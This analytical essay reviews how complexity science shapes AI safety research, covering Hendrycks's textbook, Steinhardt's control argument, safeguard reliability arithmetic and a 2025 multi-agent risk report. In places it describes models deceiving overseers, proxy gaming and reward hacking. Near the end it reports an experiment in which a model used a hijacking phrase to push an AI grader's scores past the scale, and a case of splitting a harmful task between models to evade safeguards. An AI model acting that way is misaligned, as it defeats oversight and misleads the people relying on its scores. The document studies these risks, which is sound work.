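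Their example of poor diversification was that safety researchers had put too much effort into reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error, while the wider field concentrated on deep learning. One reader was confused, thinking reinforcement learning was a kind of deep learning. A reply explained that people often use "deep learning" for the parts that are not reinforcement learning, and added that reinforcement learning had not worked out as people once hoped. Developers have since made it central to training their leading models, so anyone who abandoned it in 2022 would have made the opposite mistake. This supports diversification, again because forecasts are unreliable.

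### A form for researchers to fill in

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika (then at the University of Illinois) turned this outlook into questions that researchers could answer about their own papers. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, one that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. Like Cook, they objected to naming a single root cause after an accident, because this leaves out feedback loops and circular causes. They thought people who demand a direct link between a research project and a particular failure make the same mistake.

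The X-Risk Sheet has fifteen questions. In one, researchers identify the hazards or failures their work affects directly. In the next, "Diffuse Effects", they identify the contributing factors it affects if it reduces risk indirectly, such as safety culture, the cost of adding a safety feature, the quality of monitoring tools, the resources of safety teams and the judgement of leaders. Another question is whether the approach depends on human reliability. It is based on a law attributed to Gilb, that any system that depends on human reliability is unreliable. Researchers also have to say how their work might make dangers arise sooner.

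Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in the form for three papers, two of which Hendrycks had co-written. The first is about adversarial training, which makes a model more robust by attacking it while it learns. They list better protection for monitoring tools and a stronger safety culture among its indirect benefits, on the grounds that the research gave other people a metric to work on. The second paper introduces Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text-based adventure games with labels for the morality of each action, and they mention safety culture here too. The third improves anomaly detectors by showing them a wide range of real outliers, and for this one they mention audits, incident reports and the study of near misses.

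These answers show that the question is limited, because a researcher can name a contributing factor without saying how much the work changes it or how anyone would find out. Almost any new dataset gives people a metric, so a researcher could claim that almost any of them improves safety culture. The form may still be a useful prompt, since a researcher who has only thought about accuracy might notice that people are more likely to adopt a cheaper safety feature.

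The questions about capabilities are stricter. Hendrycks and Mazeika wanted researchers to measure a method's effect on general ability as well as on safety, and Hendrycks repeated this advice in his textbook. They plotted the accuracy of image classifiers against their skill at detecting anomalies, and found that more accurate models were generally better at detecting anomalies too. To count as progress on safety, a method has to do better than its accuracy alone would predict. Unlike the question about diffuse effects, this is a test that a method can fail, but it doesn't come from complexity science. Researchers also still answer the questions about their own work. In the Jiminy Cricket example, the researchers had modified a popular software library so that the language model GPT-2 would produce text faster. They disclosed this as a contribution to general capabilities, but left the relevant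 box unchecked because other tools already offered similar speed.

The mathematics in the paper comes from reliability engineering. If a system succeeds with probability p, it has k "nines" of reliability, where

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

so a system that works 99.99% of the time has four nines. One more nine makes permanent failure ten times less likely. If catastrophes arrive at random and at a constant rate, civilisation would last ten times longer on average. Hendrycks and Mazeika admitted that this assumption is simplistic. It also fits badly with the rest of their analysis, since in a system full of feedback loops one failure can make the next more likely.

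### Steinhardt's argument about control

Jacob Steinhardt, in whose Berkeley lab Hendrycks had been a doctoral student, applied the same outlook to the models. *Complex Systems are Hard to Control* (Steinhardt, 2023) argued that deep neural networks are complex adaptive systems, whose many components adapt to their environment and to one another. These components are the network's layers and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Steinhardt thought that straightforward attempts to control such systems tend to have unintended consequences, and that ordinary engineering does not solve the problem.

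Steinhardt's examples came from outside AI. A city builds a motorway to relieve congestion, but the motorway attracts so many new drivers that traffic gets worse. A park introduces a predator to control an invasive species, and the predator eats native animals as well. A central bank cuts interest rates to stimulate growth, and investors take risks that end in a bubble. Steinhardt blamed these failures on feedback loops, which let a system resist a change or overreact to it, and on emergence, which means that nobody can trace the failure to one component.

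His best example was the COVID-19 pandemic, because it shows both a feedback loop and the quantity that the loop holds steady. People became less careful when cases fell and more careful when cases rose. For a time, this kept the average number of people each patient infected close to one, and many policies had surprisingly little effect.

Steinhardt disclosed that GPT-4 had produced the examples of complex systems and the reasons they are hard to control. That doesn't make them false, but they illustrate a conclusion and are not a sample of attempts to control such systems. A list of successes would also have been easy to compile. Vaccination, for instance, eradicated smallpox even though people and viruses both adapt.

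From comparisons like these, he and GPT-4 derived six safety measures.

| Measure | Reasoning |
| --- | --- |
| Avoid gradual incentives towards bad behaviour | Low doses of antibiotics breed resistant bacteria. A model trained under weak overseers may learn to fool them and then improve as oversight improves, so good oversight should come first. |
| Consider not building some systems | Biologists recognise that certain engineered organisms are too dangerous to make without strong justification. |
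| Keep AI systems diverse | Models that differ can check one another, but copies of one model may all acquire the same unwanted goal. |
| Avoid positive feedback loops | A model that improves its own ability to learn could change very quickly. |
| Grow large safe systems from small safe ones | This is Gall's maxim. Developers should make a model safe throughout its initial training, since later adjustments may not repair it. |
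| Train models to have limited aims | Financial rules cap banks' exposure to certain risks. A model could learn to stop pursuing a goal after a certain point. |

Researchers could test the antibiotic comparison by training one model under overseers who gradually improve and another under good overseers from the start, then seeing which model deceives its overseers more. Steinhardt did not report such an experiment. One commenter expected even good oversight from the start to fail eventually, because no human oversight would be good enough once a model is far more capable than its overseers.

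The complex systems view supports opposite recommendations about diversity among AI systems. Steinhardt noted an argument by Hendrycks that if individual AI systems have diverse goals, economic and selection pressures may leave the AI population as a whole with worse goals. Which recommendation is right would depend on how quickly successful systems spread and how well the others can restrain them. Evolutionary game theory could help answer this question, but an analogy with ecosystems is not enough.

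### Is a neural network like a market?

Steinhardt anticipated the objection that neurons in a network are not adaptive agents, whereas the parts of a market or an ecosystem are. He answered first that groups of neurons might act like agents even if single neurons do not. He compared such groups to obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which a compulsion can persist partly because the patient finds reasons to obey it. The comparison illustrates the idea but doesn't show that such groups form in artificial networks. His second answer, that networks store redundant copies of some functions and gain new behaviours as they grow, is more direct evidence that they resemble complex systems, but it doesn't show that anything inside them resists control.

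His other answer was that a model belongs to a larger system that includes its users. When developers add a safeguard, some users look for prompts that get round it. If AI writing assistants favour one style, that style may spread, enter the data for later models and become even more dominant. This answer is stronger, because people do adapt. But it also changes the claim, since the complex adaptive system is now the model together with its users, and training a safer network may do little about how users respond. Steinhardt granted that emergent goals and resistance to change were not yet common in deep networks, but he expected them to arise later.

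The most detailed critic in the comments called the thesis somewhat circular, because people partly define complexity as difficulty of understanding, and things that are hard to understand are unsurprisingly hard to control. Steinhardt's definition avoids this by referring only to interaction and adaptation, so whether a complex system is hard to understand or control has to be shown case by case. For example, traffic on the Nagoya circuit flowed freely below a critical density, so limiting the number of cars would have been an effective control.

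The same critic pointed out that most of the examples involve a single attempt. A central bank that causes a bubble can respond to it and learn from the response. This objection to the post is stronger, because feedback also lets a controller correct mistakes. Researchers on the "control of chaos" even exploit instability, since a small push at the right moment can have a large effect on an unstable system. But repeated correction requires people to notice mistakes and survive them, and a model that hides its failures would keep people from noticing.

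The critic also questioned the dismissal of modularity, the practice of dividing a system into parts that engineers can check separately. Steinhardt had observed that the branches of the US government extended their powers despite their formal separation, but he did not ask whether they would have extended them further without it. Another commenter was more hopeful and suggested that if researchers identified modules inside a network, they could test each one and then use Leveson's framework to set constraints on the whole.

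One of the critic's points is easier to answer. The critic cited GPT-4's help with the post as evidence that large models are easy to control, but writing a few examples on request is a weak test of control.

### What happened to the arguments

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, cites the 2022 paper on X-risk analysis. Hendrycks kept the broader argument in his 2024 textbook, where the conclusion to the complex-systems chapter describes AI safety as a "wicked problem" that will need continuing effort, not a mathematical puzzle that someone can solve once.

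Others doubted whether complexity science had enough to offer. In *Complex systems research as a field and its relevance to AI*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, one participant stressed that researchers need common methodological foundations to talk to one another, and thought that some interdisciplinary projects overrate intellectual diversity. A reader in a similar discussion proposed a test in which the same problem would be modeled with complexity science and with rival methods, in the same computing environment, and the answers compared. Neither Woodside and Hendrycks nor Steinhardt had made such a comparison.

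By 2025, people were reaching similar conclusions without relying on complex systems theory. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) casts doubt on safety approaches that show no sign of working on current models. This resembles Gall's advice to start from simple systems that work, but the paper's reason is that future AIs will largely be scaled-up versions of today's. Neel Nanda, who runs the team at Google DeepMind that studies the internal workings of models, had once hoped to reverse-engineer them completely. By July 2025 he regarded his field as one useful tool among many, because models had proved too messy for anyone to guarantee that they were not deceptive. His experience supports a varied portfolio of safety research.

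Woodside and Hendrycks would have counted the ecosystem monitoring and incident response in the *Singapore Consensus 2026* as contributing factors. But anyone could have borrowed incident response from aviation, which has investigated its accidents for decades.

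## What does the AI safety textbook teach about complex systems?

Hendrycks's 2024 textbook covers safety engineering in chapter 4, which is about sixty pages long, and complex systems in chapter 5, which is about forty. In chapter 5, Hendrycks repeats several of the maxims that he and Woodside took from Gall in their 2022 posts. He also argues, feature by feature, that neural networks, the companies that build them and the governments that might regulate them are all complex systems.

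### A definition that depends on what people understand

Hendrycks starts with two ways of understanding a simple system. A mechanic can follow the motion of a bicycle from the pedals to the chain to the wheels. Physicists can't follow each of the about 10²³ particles of gas in a box, but they can average over them to derive an equation for the pressure. He argues that neither approach works on a complex system, because its parts are too interdependent to average over and interact too loosely to form a mechanism.

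Hendrycks's working definition of a complex system is one with many interconnected parts and emergent features that people cannot, in practice, derive by analysing the parts in isolation. By this definition, a gas is not complex even though its temperature is emergent, because physicists eventually worked out how temperature arises from molecules. Ladyman and Wiesner, however, do count a box of gas as complex. Superconductivity, the ability of some cold materials to carry electricity without resistance, also looked complex until physicists treated pairs of electrons as the basic parts. Hendrycks concludes that complexity can be a feature of people's understanding of a system rather than of the system itself.

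This is candid, but it leaves Hendrycks open to a charge of circularity that doesn't apply to Steinhardt's definition. Hendrycks's definition includes the difficulty of understanding a system, so the fact that the systems it covers are hard to predict is not a discovery.

The definition also means that his claim about neural networks could become false. He reports that researchers have put huge effort into finding the parts of networks responsible for certain tasks, but have found only a few, and rarely any for high-level behaviour. If they found a network's equivalent of the electron pair, neural networks would no longer be complex by his definition, even though the networks themselves would not have changed.

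### The seven hallmarks

Because complexity is a matter of degree, Hendrycks lists seven features that complex systems tend to share and looks for each in neural networks.

| Hallmark | Example from nature or society | Evidence from AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emergence | A hundred army ants walk in circles until they die, while tens of thousands act as a colony | Larger language models become able to do three-digit arithmetic |
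| Feedback and nonlinearity | Rich people reinvest their returns and get richer | A little noise added to a picture of a cat can make a classifier confidently wrong |
| Self-organisation | Ants switch to foraging when the colony finds food, though no ant gives orders | Training settles which parts of a network do what, without a plan |
| Self-organised criticality (a system keeps itself near a tipping point) | One more grain can set off an avalanche of any size on a sandpile | Some abilities switch on suddenly |
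| Distributed functionality (parts share tasks loosely) | A crowd's average guess of an ox's weight is almost exactly right | One feature activates many neurons, and one neuron responds to many features |
| Scalable structure (properties follow power laws) | An animal's metabolic rate rises more slowly than its weight | A language model's error follows a power law in its size and its training data |
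| Adaptive behaviour | Bees fan their wings to cool an overheated hive | A model picks up a new task from a few examples in its prompt |

The evidence is uneven. Nonlinearity is a very weak criterion, since a pocket calculator meets it by squaring a number. It does help explain why networks are hard to analyse part by part, because without the nonlinear steps between layers, a network of any depth would reduce to a single linear operation. On self-organisation, Hendrycks grants that the training algorithm exerts some top-down control.

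Criticality is the weakest entry. The textbook's main example is "grokking", a kind of sudden jump in test results that the 2021 roadmap also described. In the study the textbook cites, the network's accuracy on unfamiliar examples stayed near zero for the first 100,000 training steps and reached almost 100% by the millionth. The rise may have taken up to nine times as long as the flat period before it, and would look most abrupt on a logarithmic scale. Even a truly sudden jump would be evidence only that the network crossed a threshold once. Self-organised criticality requires a system to keep returning to its critical state, as a sandpile returns to its critical slope while grains fall on it.

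The ox is also an odd choice, because the crowd did not have to interact to estimate its weight well. At a village fair in 1906, 787 people guessed the weight, and their average was 1,197 pounds, one pound below the true figure. Hendrycks had just described averaging many separate quantities as the statistical approach to simple systems.

### The equations

Chapter 5 does contain some mathematics, mostly power laws. The best known is Kleiber's law, by which an animal's metabolic rate R rises with its body mass M as

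R ∝ M^(3/4)

so an elephant five times as heavy as a horse uses only about 3.3 times as much energy. Hendrycks then gives a small derivation. Among mammals, heart rate varies as M^(−1/4) and lifespan as M^(1/4). When one multiplies them the mass cancels out, so a typical mammal of any species gets about 1.5 billion heartbeats. Cities follow power laws too, with an exponent of 0.85 for infrastructure such as roads and pipes and 1.15 for crime and cases of flu. On those figures, a city twice the size of another in the same country would have about 80% more road but about 120% more crime.

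The equation for language models comes from DeepMind's paper on its Chinchilla model:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error. N is the size of the model, D is the amount of training data, and E is the error that would remain however large N and D became. The researchers fitted the other constants to experiments with models of different sizes. Developers can use the formula to estimate how well a larger model will predict text before training it. This is in some tension with the chapter's account of emergence, because overall error falls smoothly and predictably, yet Hendrycks says particular skills appear without warning. He does not explain in this chapter how the two fit together. If someone could work out from the loss when a skill will appear, his warnings about scaling would be somewhat less convincing.

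The chapter's one dynamical model is the logistic map, which describes a population that grows when food is plentiful and shrinks when it is crowded:

xₙ₊₁ = r xₙ (1 − xₙ)

Here xₙ is the population in generation n, as a fraction of the maximum its environment can support, and r is its growth rate. Hendrycks plots the results for r = 3.2 and r = 3.8, on either side of a threshold at about 3.57. At 3.2, populations that start at 0.400 and 0.401 both end up alternating between about 0.51 and 0.80. At 3.8, they stay close for about five generations and then separate. By the twelfth generation, one is at 0.33 and the other is at 0.82. This sensitivity to small initial differences is called chaos.

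The logistic map illustrates this well, but it also undermines part of the chapter. It has only one variable and one equation, yet nobody can forecast it far ahead without knowing its starting point perfectly. Unpredictability therefore does not require many interacting parts. Knowing a mechanism exactly also does not guarantee control over it, as Hendrycks's discussion of bicycles suggests.

He never applies the equation to AI. In his main feedback loop involving AI, organisations hand decisions to AI systems because the systems are fast, events speed up until people cannot keep pace, and organisations then need more AI to cope. This is plausible, but a modeller would have to specify how much each new system speeds things up and what might limit the process, because those details determine whether the loop keeps accelerating or levels off.

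Chapter 5 has no exercises, and students do not build or run a model, although the book's website offers quizzes and discussion questions. On the website, Hendrycks also recommends John Miller and Scott Page's introduction to computational models of social life, which the printed reading list omits. Chapter 7 covers game theory and evolutionary pressures, so students can learn about strategies that spread through a population without connecting the subject to complexity science.

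### Companies and campaigns

Hendrycks then looks for the hallmarks in organisations. A company has a brand identity and a culture that no employee has alone. Its work continues as people join and leave because it usually has more people who can do a task than it needs. Projects that get slightly more money at the start tend to produce better results, which attract more money.

Hendrycks applies some of these ideas loosely. He defines scalable structure by power laws, but his evidence for it in politics is that governments have local and national levels and that campaigns have regional organisers. These examples show a hierarchy, and he gives no exponent or measurement of what changes with size.

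His most specific claim is that opponents of a cause let the subject on to the political agenda if they have little influence and try to keep it off if they have a moderate amount. Very influential opponents may let it on so that they can argue against it. A political scientist could check this against the history of legislation.

He advises campaigners for AI safety to build relationships and keep up momentum through long periods without visible progress, so that they are ready when the political climate changes, which seems sensible. He adds that it may be impossible to tell which campaign deserves credit for a success, because an earlier one that seemed to achieve nothing may have laid the groundwork. This is sometimes true, but campaigners can use the same argument to defend almost any failure.

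### Which lessons can people use?

Hendrycks draws five lessons for AI safety from the study of complex systems. The most useful is that a safe system may stop being safe when developers scale it up. He supports it with a study of proxy gaming, which happens when a model scores well on a stand-in for what people want but does worse at what they actually want. Above a certain number of parameters, the models' proxy scores rose steeply while their performance on the intended goal fell. This lesson is testable, because other researchers can check whether new models show the same jump.

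It also leads to a procedure in chapter 4. Hendrycks recommends that developers increase computing power by a factor of about three from one training run to the next, instead of ten, so that fewer new abilities appear at once. He also recommends that they screen each model for hazardous abilities, release it to users in stages and keep monitoring it afterwards. A hundredfold increase in computing power takes two tenfold steps but five threefold steps, which give a developer more chances to stop. Hendrycks does not say why he chose three. Smaller steps help most when a dangerous ability first appears in a weak form, but he points out that a model might not attempt deception until it is good enough to succeed.

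That procedure also gives some content to Gall's maxim about growing working systems from simpler ones, which Hendrycks counts as a separate lesson.

Another lesson is that armchair analysis is limited, so people will have to learn by trial and error. Drug companies run clinical trials because nobody can foresee every effect of a new drug on the body. In 2016, Microsoft had to withdraw its chatbot Tay from Twitter after 16 hours because it had started posting racist and sexist comments, apparently picked up from users. Developers therefore have to run experiments before they release a system. But Hendrycks warns in chapter 4 that society cannot risk some events happening even once. Trial and error is safe only where people can survive the errors, and he doesn't describe how to design an AI trial that is realistic enough to be informative and contained enough to be safe. A closed test of Tay,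 for example, would have had to imitate the contact with the public that caused its problem.

The textbook also teaches that any system which depends on human reliability is unreliable, so designers should make sure that one person's mistake cannot cause a catastrophe. Hendrycks thinks AI systems will probably act too fast for people to approve each decision. He suggests that other AI systems might supervise them, but acknowledges that this has its own risks. Anyone can test the point about speed by timing human reviewers, but it applies equally to a simple machine that acts quickly, so complexity adds little to the argument.

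The remaining lesson is Gall's point that a system's subgoals can displace its original goal. Hendrycks offers this only as a warning. Researchers could test for it by giving an agent a long task in which one subgoal stops being useful halfway through, then measuring how much effort the agent keeps spending on that subgoal. Hendrycks does not propose such a test in the chapter.

### Interventions that backfire

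In the last part of chapter 5, on attempts to fix complex systems, Hendrycks calls AI safety a wicked problem, meaning one that, like inequality, has no single cause and no clear point at which it is solved. He says every wicked problem is unique because every complex system is. This is in some tension with the chapter's use of ants and bees to draw lessons for AI, even though he allows that similar systems can teach us something.

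Many of his examples are failures. The organisers of the 1994 Caribbean Cup, a football tournament, made goals in extra time count double. Barbados needed to beat Grenada by two goals and was leading 2–1 near the end of normal time, so its players tried to score an own goal to force extra time, when a single goal would give them a two-goal win. In Northern Ireland, a 2012 scheme paid businesses slightly more to burn wood pellets than the pellets cost, and some reportedly heated empty buildings.

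These are good stories, but complexity science isn't needed to explain them. Anyone who had compared the subsidy with the price of pellets would have found the flaw. The stories are more like the 2016 example of a cleaning robot that switched off its vision so it would see no mess. In each case, someone wrote a bad rule and a person or machine followed it.

The driving examples make better use of the theory. In 1989, Mexico City began restricting the days people could drive, based on their number plates. Emissions fell at first, then rose above their old level because people bought extra cars, which tended to be older and more polluting. The Netherlands began building cycle routes in the 1970s, and by 2018 people there made about 27% of their trips by bicycle. Hendrycks compares a system to a ball in a valley. Mexico City's rule pushed the ball uphill, and it rolled back. The Dutch routes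 moved the valley, so the ball settled in a new place.

He admits that his accounts of stable states are largely speculative, and he borrows the picture from dynamical systems theory without its measurements. For AI, he recommends changing research culture and reducing competition between developers instead of fixing faulty products one at a time. He may be right, but the ball-and-valley picture does not help estimate how much competition a company can face before it starts skipping safety checks.

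His selection is fairer than Steinhardt's because he includes successes: the eradication of smallpox, the recovery of the ozone layer and the decline of smoking.

### What chapter 4 offers instead

Readers of chapter 4 come away with quantities they can use. The simplest is the total risk from a system, which Hendrycks finds by adding up its hazards:

Risk = Σ P(h) × severity(h) × exposure(h) × vulnerability(h)

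The textbook's risk formula splits the "hazard" of the 2022 course into the probability of an accident and its severity, and keeps exposure and vulnerability as factors. On a wet floor, the probability depends on how slippery the surface is, and the severity on whether it is carpet or marble. Hendrycks says the formula is not meant to be mathematically rigorous, but it is still practical, because a manager who cannot replace a marble floor can reduce exposure by closing the corridor. He also prefers setting a target to seeking a final solution, and suggests making catastrophic risks negligible, for instance by keeping the chance of an existential catastrophe below 0.01% per century.

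The textbook uses the nines of reliability, as Hendrycks and Mazeika had in 2022, and adds a table of how many decisions a system can be expected to make before a mistake. Raising reliability from 0.99 to 0.9999 multiplies that number by 100, while raising it from 0.4 to 0.8 only triples it. The measure leaves out how serious a mistake is, so a game-playing program and a car can have the same number of nines and very different risks.

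Hendrycks also shows where such calculations fail. Suppose that a gamble pays $15 with a probability of 99.9% and loses $10,000 otherwise. Its expected value is

0.999 × 15 − 0.001 × 10,000 = $4.985

and it looks worth taking. If the chance of losing is 0.3% instead of 0.1%, the expected value is −$15.045. The break-even point is at about 0.15%, and nobody can estimate the probability of an unprecedented AI disaster that precisely. He thinks rare and extreme events are especially likely in highly connected systems, where one failure can set off others, which is one of the few places where an idea from complexity science affects how he does the arithmetic.

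Chapter 4 also includes qualitative models of how accidents happen. Jens Rasmussen's risk management framework traces responsibility for an accident through six levels, from the government down to the work itself. Sidney Dekker's theory of "drift into failure" describes how an organisation relaxes its procedures in small steps that each seem harmless. Both models account for interactions, but Hendrycks's usable quantities come mostly from the parts of the chapter that treat hazards and safeguards one at a time.

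His example of a crowded party could have connected the two. When people keep spilling drinks, he advises the host to find a bigger room or invite fewer guests, since asking the clumsy ones to take care would not do much. Crowd density is the variable that matters, as it was on the circuit in Nagoya, where researchers later measured the density at which traffic jams began.

### Three safeguards with a shared flaw

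A small change to chapter 4's arithmetic can represent one kind of dependence between safeguards. Suppose that an AI system has three, and that each misses 1% of failures. If they miss independently of one another, the chance that all three miss the same failure is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one in a million. Now suppose that 10% of each safeguard's misses come from a shared cause that defeats all three together. The shared cause alone lets through

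0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001

or one failure in a thousand, which is a thousand times worse. The remaining misses are independent and add less than one in a million. If m is the rate at which each safeguard misses and β is the share of misses due to the common cause, the general formula is approximately

P(all miss) ≈ βm + [(1 − β)m]³

Reliability engineers call this a beta-factor model. With m at 1%, it gives these results:

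| Share of misses from the common cause | Chance that all three miss | Compared with independent safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | The same |
| 0.1% | About 1 in 90,000 | 11 times worse |
| 1% | About 1 in 10,000 | 100 times worse |
| 10% | About 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 times worse |
| All | 1 in 100 | 10,000 times worse |

Adding a fourth safeguard with the same flaw would barely help, since the shared cause would still let through one failure in a thousand. Reducing the shared portion from 10% to 1% would make the system about ten times safer.

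The safeguards in Hendrycks are weaker, since each lets through 10% of the remaining danger. The three safeguards are training a model to refuse harmful requests, giving it an artificial conscience, and using other AI systems as watchdogs. If a tenth of their misses had a common cause, about one threat in 93 would get past all three, eleven times as many as if the misses were independent. A shared flaw therefore increases the risk by a larger factor when the individual safeguards are better.

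He warns that layers of defence can interact. For example, someone who avoids other people to escape infection may end up with a weaker immune system. But he does not adjust his multiplication for such interactions. Developers could estimate β by running the same attacks against every safeguard and counting how many of the attacks that get past one safeguard also get past the others. They could start with safeguards built on the same underlying model.

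### The course and its readers

Chapter 5 lacks modelling partly because Hendrycks wrote the 603-page book for people with no background in AI or philosophy, and he put formulas in only a few places. The book is free to read online and is also available as an audiobook. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, which announced the book, invited applications for an online course based on it that would run from July to October 2024. The course had taught more than 500 students by 27 June 2025, according to Smith (2025) in *AI Safety & Society Textbook*, a message promoting the book to a mailing list on social choice and AI. This is the course's own count, and it doesn't show how many students worked through chapter 5, as Hendrycks invites readers to choose their chapters.

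The programme for the Center's 2022 course for machine learning researchers listed no lecture on complex systems. The new course is for a general audience, and its website lists complex systems theory and safety engineering among the key topics. CeSIA's online textbook introduces the systemic side of AI safety through social harms, whereas Hendrycks's students start with ants, sandpiles and power laws.

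The endorsements printed in Hendrycks's textbook give little idea of what experts think of chapter 5. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, praises the book's account of coordination problems, and the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak recommends it even to people who disagree with some of the arguments. David Krueger of Cambridge mentions the "full complexities of AI risk", but he appears to mean only that the subject is complicated.

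In *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, a review of the 2022 course, an oil and gas engineer with experience of engineering safety found safety engineering's way of thinking especially valuable. The reviewer also said they had never worked in machine learning.

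## Which parts of the 2025 multi-agent risk report come from complexity science?

Hendrycks's textbook covers game theory and complex systems in separate chapters. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) combines the two, along with computer security, in one list of the ways that groups of AI agents can cause harm. Four of the seven "risk factors" on the list draw mainly on complexity science: network effects and selection pressures, for which the report gives a fair amount of evidence, and destabilising dynamics and emergent agency, for which it gives little.

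The report has 44 authors. Lewis Hammond, research director of the Cooperative AI Foundation, led and edited it, and the others worked at universities, research institutes and companies such as Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to a note on the first page, authorship does not mean agreement with every claim. Specialists led the sections closest to their own work. Wolfram Barfuss of Bonn, who studies how the behaviour of learning agents changes over time, led the section on destabilising dynamics. The Anh Han of Teesside, who works on evolutionary game theory, co-led the section on selection pressures.

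### The scope rule and the three failures

Hammond and colleagues covered risks that appear only among several AI agents, become much harder to deal with there, or take a different form. They left out any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single system, such as the problem of aligning that system.

"Much harder" is a loose criterion. For example, Hammond and colleagues include human biases, even though a single model can pick them up from its training text, because some would do particular damage between agents, such as the habit of assuming that one side's gain in a negotiation must be the other's loss.

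The 2025 report sorts failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and how far the agents' objectives agree. *Miscoordination* occurs when agents with the same objective fail to act compatibly. *Conflict* occurs when agents with different but overlapping objectives reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. This definition covers wars, but also two companies failing to agree on a profitable deal. *Collusion* is cooperation where people want competition, as when sellers' pricing programs together keep prices high.

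This scheme comes from game theory and economics. It depends on what the agents want and what people want from them, not on how many agents there are, which ones interact or how their behaviour changes over time. The report covers those questions under its risk factors, the mechanisms that make failures more likely.

### Where the seven risk factors come from

| Risk factor | Meaning | Main source |
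| --- | --- | --- |
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others do not, and may have reasons to hide them | Economics and game theory |
| Network effects | Small changes in the agents or their connections can greatly change the behaviour of the whole group | Network models |
| Selection pressures | Training, and people's choices about which agents to keep, can favour undesirable behaviour | Evolutionary theory |
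| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to one another can create feedback loops and become unpredictable | Dynamical systems |
| Commitment and trust | Agents that cannot make believable promises miss chances to cooperate, while those that can may also make believable threats | Game theory |
| Emergent agency | A group has goals or abilities that none of its members has | Complexity science and biology |
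| Multi-agent security | Groups of agents create new methods of attack and new targets | Computer security |

Hammond and colleagues say they added perspectives from complex systems and security to the game theory usually used in cooperative AI research. The sources in the table are approximate, but the examples and citations in each section mostly support them. The section on information asymmetries starts from George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of used cars, in which buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad may refuse to buy either. The section on commitment draws on political scientists' explanations of war. The definition of network effects, by contrast, cites Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam's introduction to complexity science.

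The clearest borrowing is in the section on destabilising dynamics. Game theorists usually look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player would gain by departing alone. Agents that keep learning from one another may never settle into one, so Hammond and colleagues treat the group as a dynamical system. In symbols, this amounts to

dx/dt = F(x, θ)

where x is everything that changes and θ is everything that stays fixed. If the agents do not learn, x contains their actions and the state of their surroundings, and their strategies are part of θ. If they do learn, their strategies move into x, and θ contains settings such as how fast they learn. A phase transition happens where a small change in θ creates or destroys a pattern of behaviour that the group could settle into. The traffic model had the same structure, with the drivers' promptness as one of the fixed settings.

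The section on selection pressures borrows more loosely from complexity science. Hammond and colleagues recommend evolutionary game theory, including its measure of how quickly agents copy their more successful peers. They compare training a single model to the growth of one organism, and the choices of developers and customers to natural selection. The distinction is sensible, but they then call training the most important selection pressure on today's AI systems, which would make almost anything a model learns a result of selection. *New Report*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement of 19 February 2025, defines selection pressures more narrowly, as competition, repeated releases and continual learning that favour undesirable behaviour.

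The section on emergent agency starts with the example of termites. One termite cannot build a mound and probably doesn't have that goal, but ascribing the goal to the colony helps predict what it will do. Hammond and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in ascribing a goal to a group whenever this helps predict its behaviour. They admit that applying this to advanced AI agents is speculative.

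### Thirteen cases

The report's 13 case studies consist of seven published results, three historical cases and three new experiments. Hammond and colleagues ran the experiments where they could find no published result or historical case. The counts below come from their table of the factors each case illustrates, and add up to more than 13 because eight cases illustrate two factors each.

| Risk factor | New experiments | Published results | Historical cases | Total |
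| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information asymmetries | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Network effects | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Selection pressures | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Destabilising dynamics | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Commitment and trust | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Emergent agency | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Multi-agent security | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

Destabilising dynamics has the most developed theory of any factor but only two cases: the 2010 flash crash, which Hendrycks and colleagues had already used in 2021, and a war game in which language models played rival countries and escalated. The lack of a new experiment is consistent with the group's policy, since suitable cases existed. But the theory is meant to identify the point at which a stable group of agents becomes unstable, and neither case includes a measurement of that point.

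The historical cases also involve much simpler technology than the advanced AI in the report's title. The flash crash involved high-frequency trading programs, and another case involved price-setting software at German petrol stations. The third is the Soviet Union's "Dead Hand", an automated system meant to guarantee nuclear retaliation even if the country's leaders were incapacitated.

The report's evidence for emergent agency is confused. Hammond and colleagues say in a footnote that this is the only section without a case study, yet they list two for it in the overview table. One is the German petrol stations, where margins rose after competing stations adopted pricing software. That may well be collusion, but each station was already seeking profit, so it is a weak example of a goal that only the group has. In the other, people got past safeguards by giving the hard parts of a harmful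 task to a capable, cautious model and the objectionable parts to a weaker, less restricted one. Hammond and colleagues appear to cite this case in their definition as an example of mere accumulation, which they contrast with emergence.

The failure modes also don't cover every case in the table. Five of the 13 cases, including the flash crash, have no failure mode marked, and four of those five involve network effects or emergent agency. The speed of the trading programs and their reactions to one another explain more about the flash crash than the traders' objectives do, although it could be called a conflict because the traders had competing interests and many of them lost money. Hammond and colleagues allow for failures that agents' objectives don't fully explain by noting that some risks come from agents' incompetence or vulnerability. Complexity science therefore helped them describe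 failures in which the agents' aims hardly matter, as well as giving them extra causes for the three game-theoretic failures.

One of the new experiments tracked how news articles lost facts as a language model repeatedly rewrote them, and another tested whether a model would attack its overseer. For the second, the researchers trained a small language model, Llama 2 7B Chat, on 120 invented documents that mentioned a phrase for hijacking other models. They then told it to write film reviews that would score as highly as possible. When told that another language model would score the reviews, it used the phrase about 4% of the time and got scores of 1,000 on a scale meant to stop at 10. It never used the phrase when told that a human would score them.

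The result is worrying for anyone who plans to use AI systems to supervise other AI systems, but it may not fit the scope rule, because a model might exploit a bug in an ordinary scoring program in much the same way. The 2016 list of safety problems already included such exploits under reward hacking.

### Two cars and an ambulance

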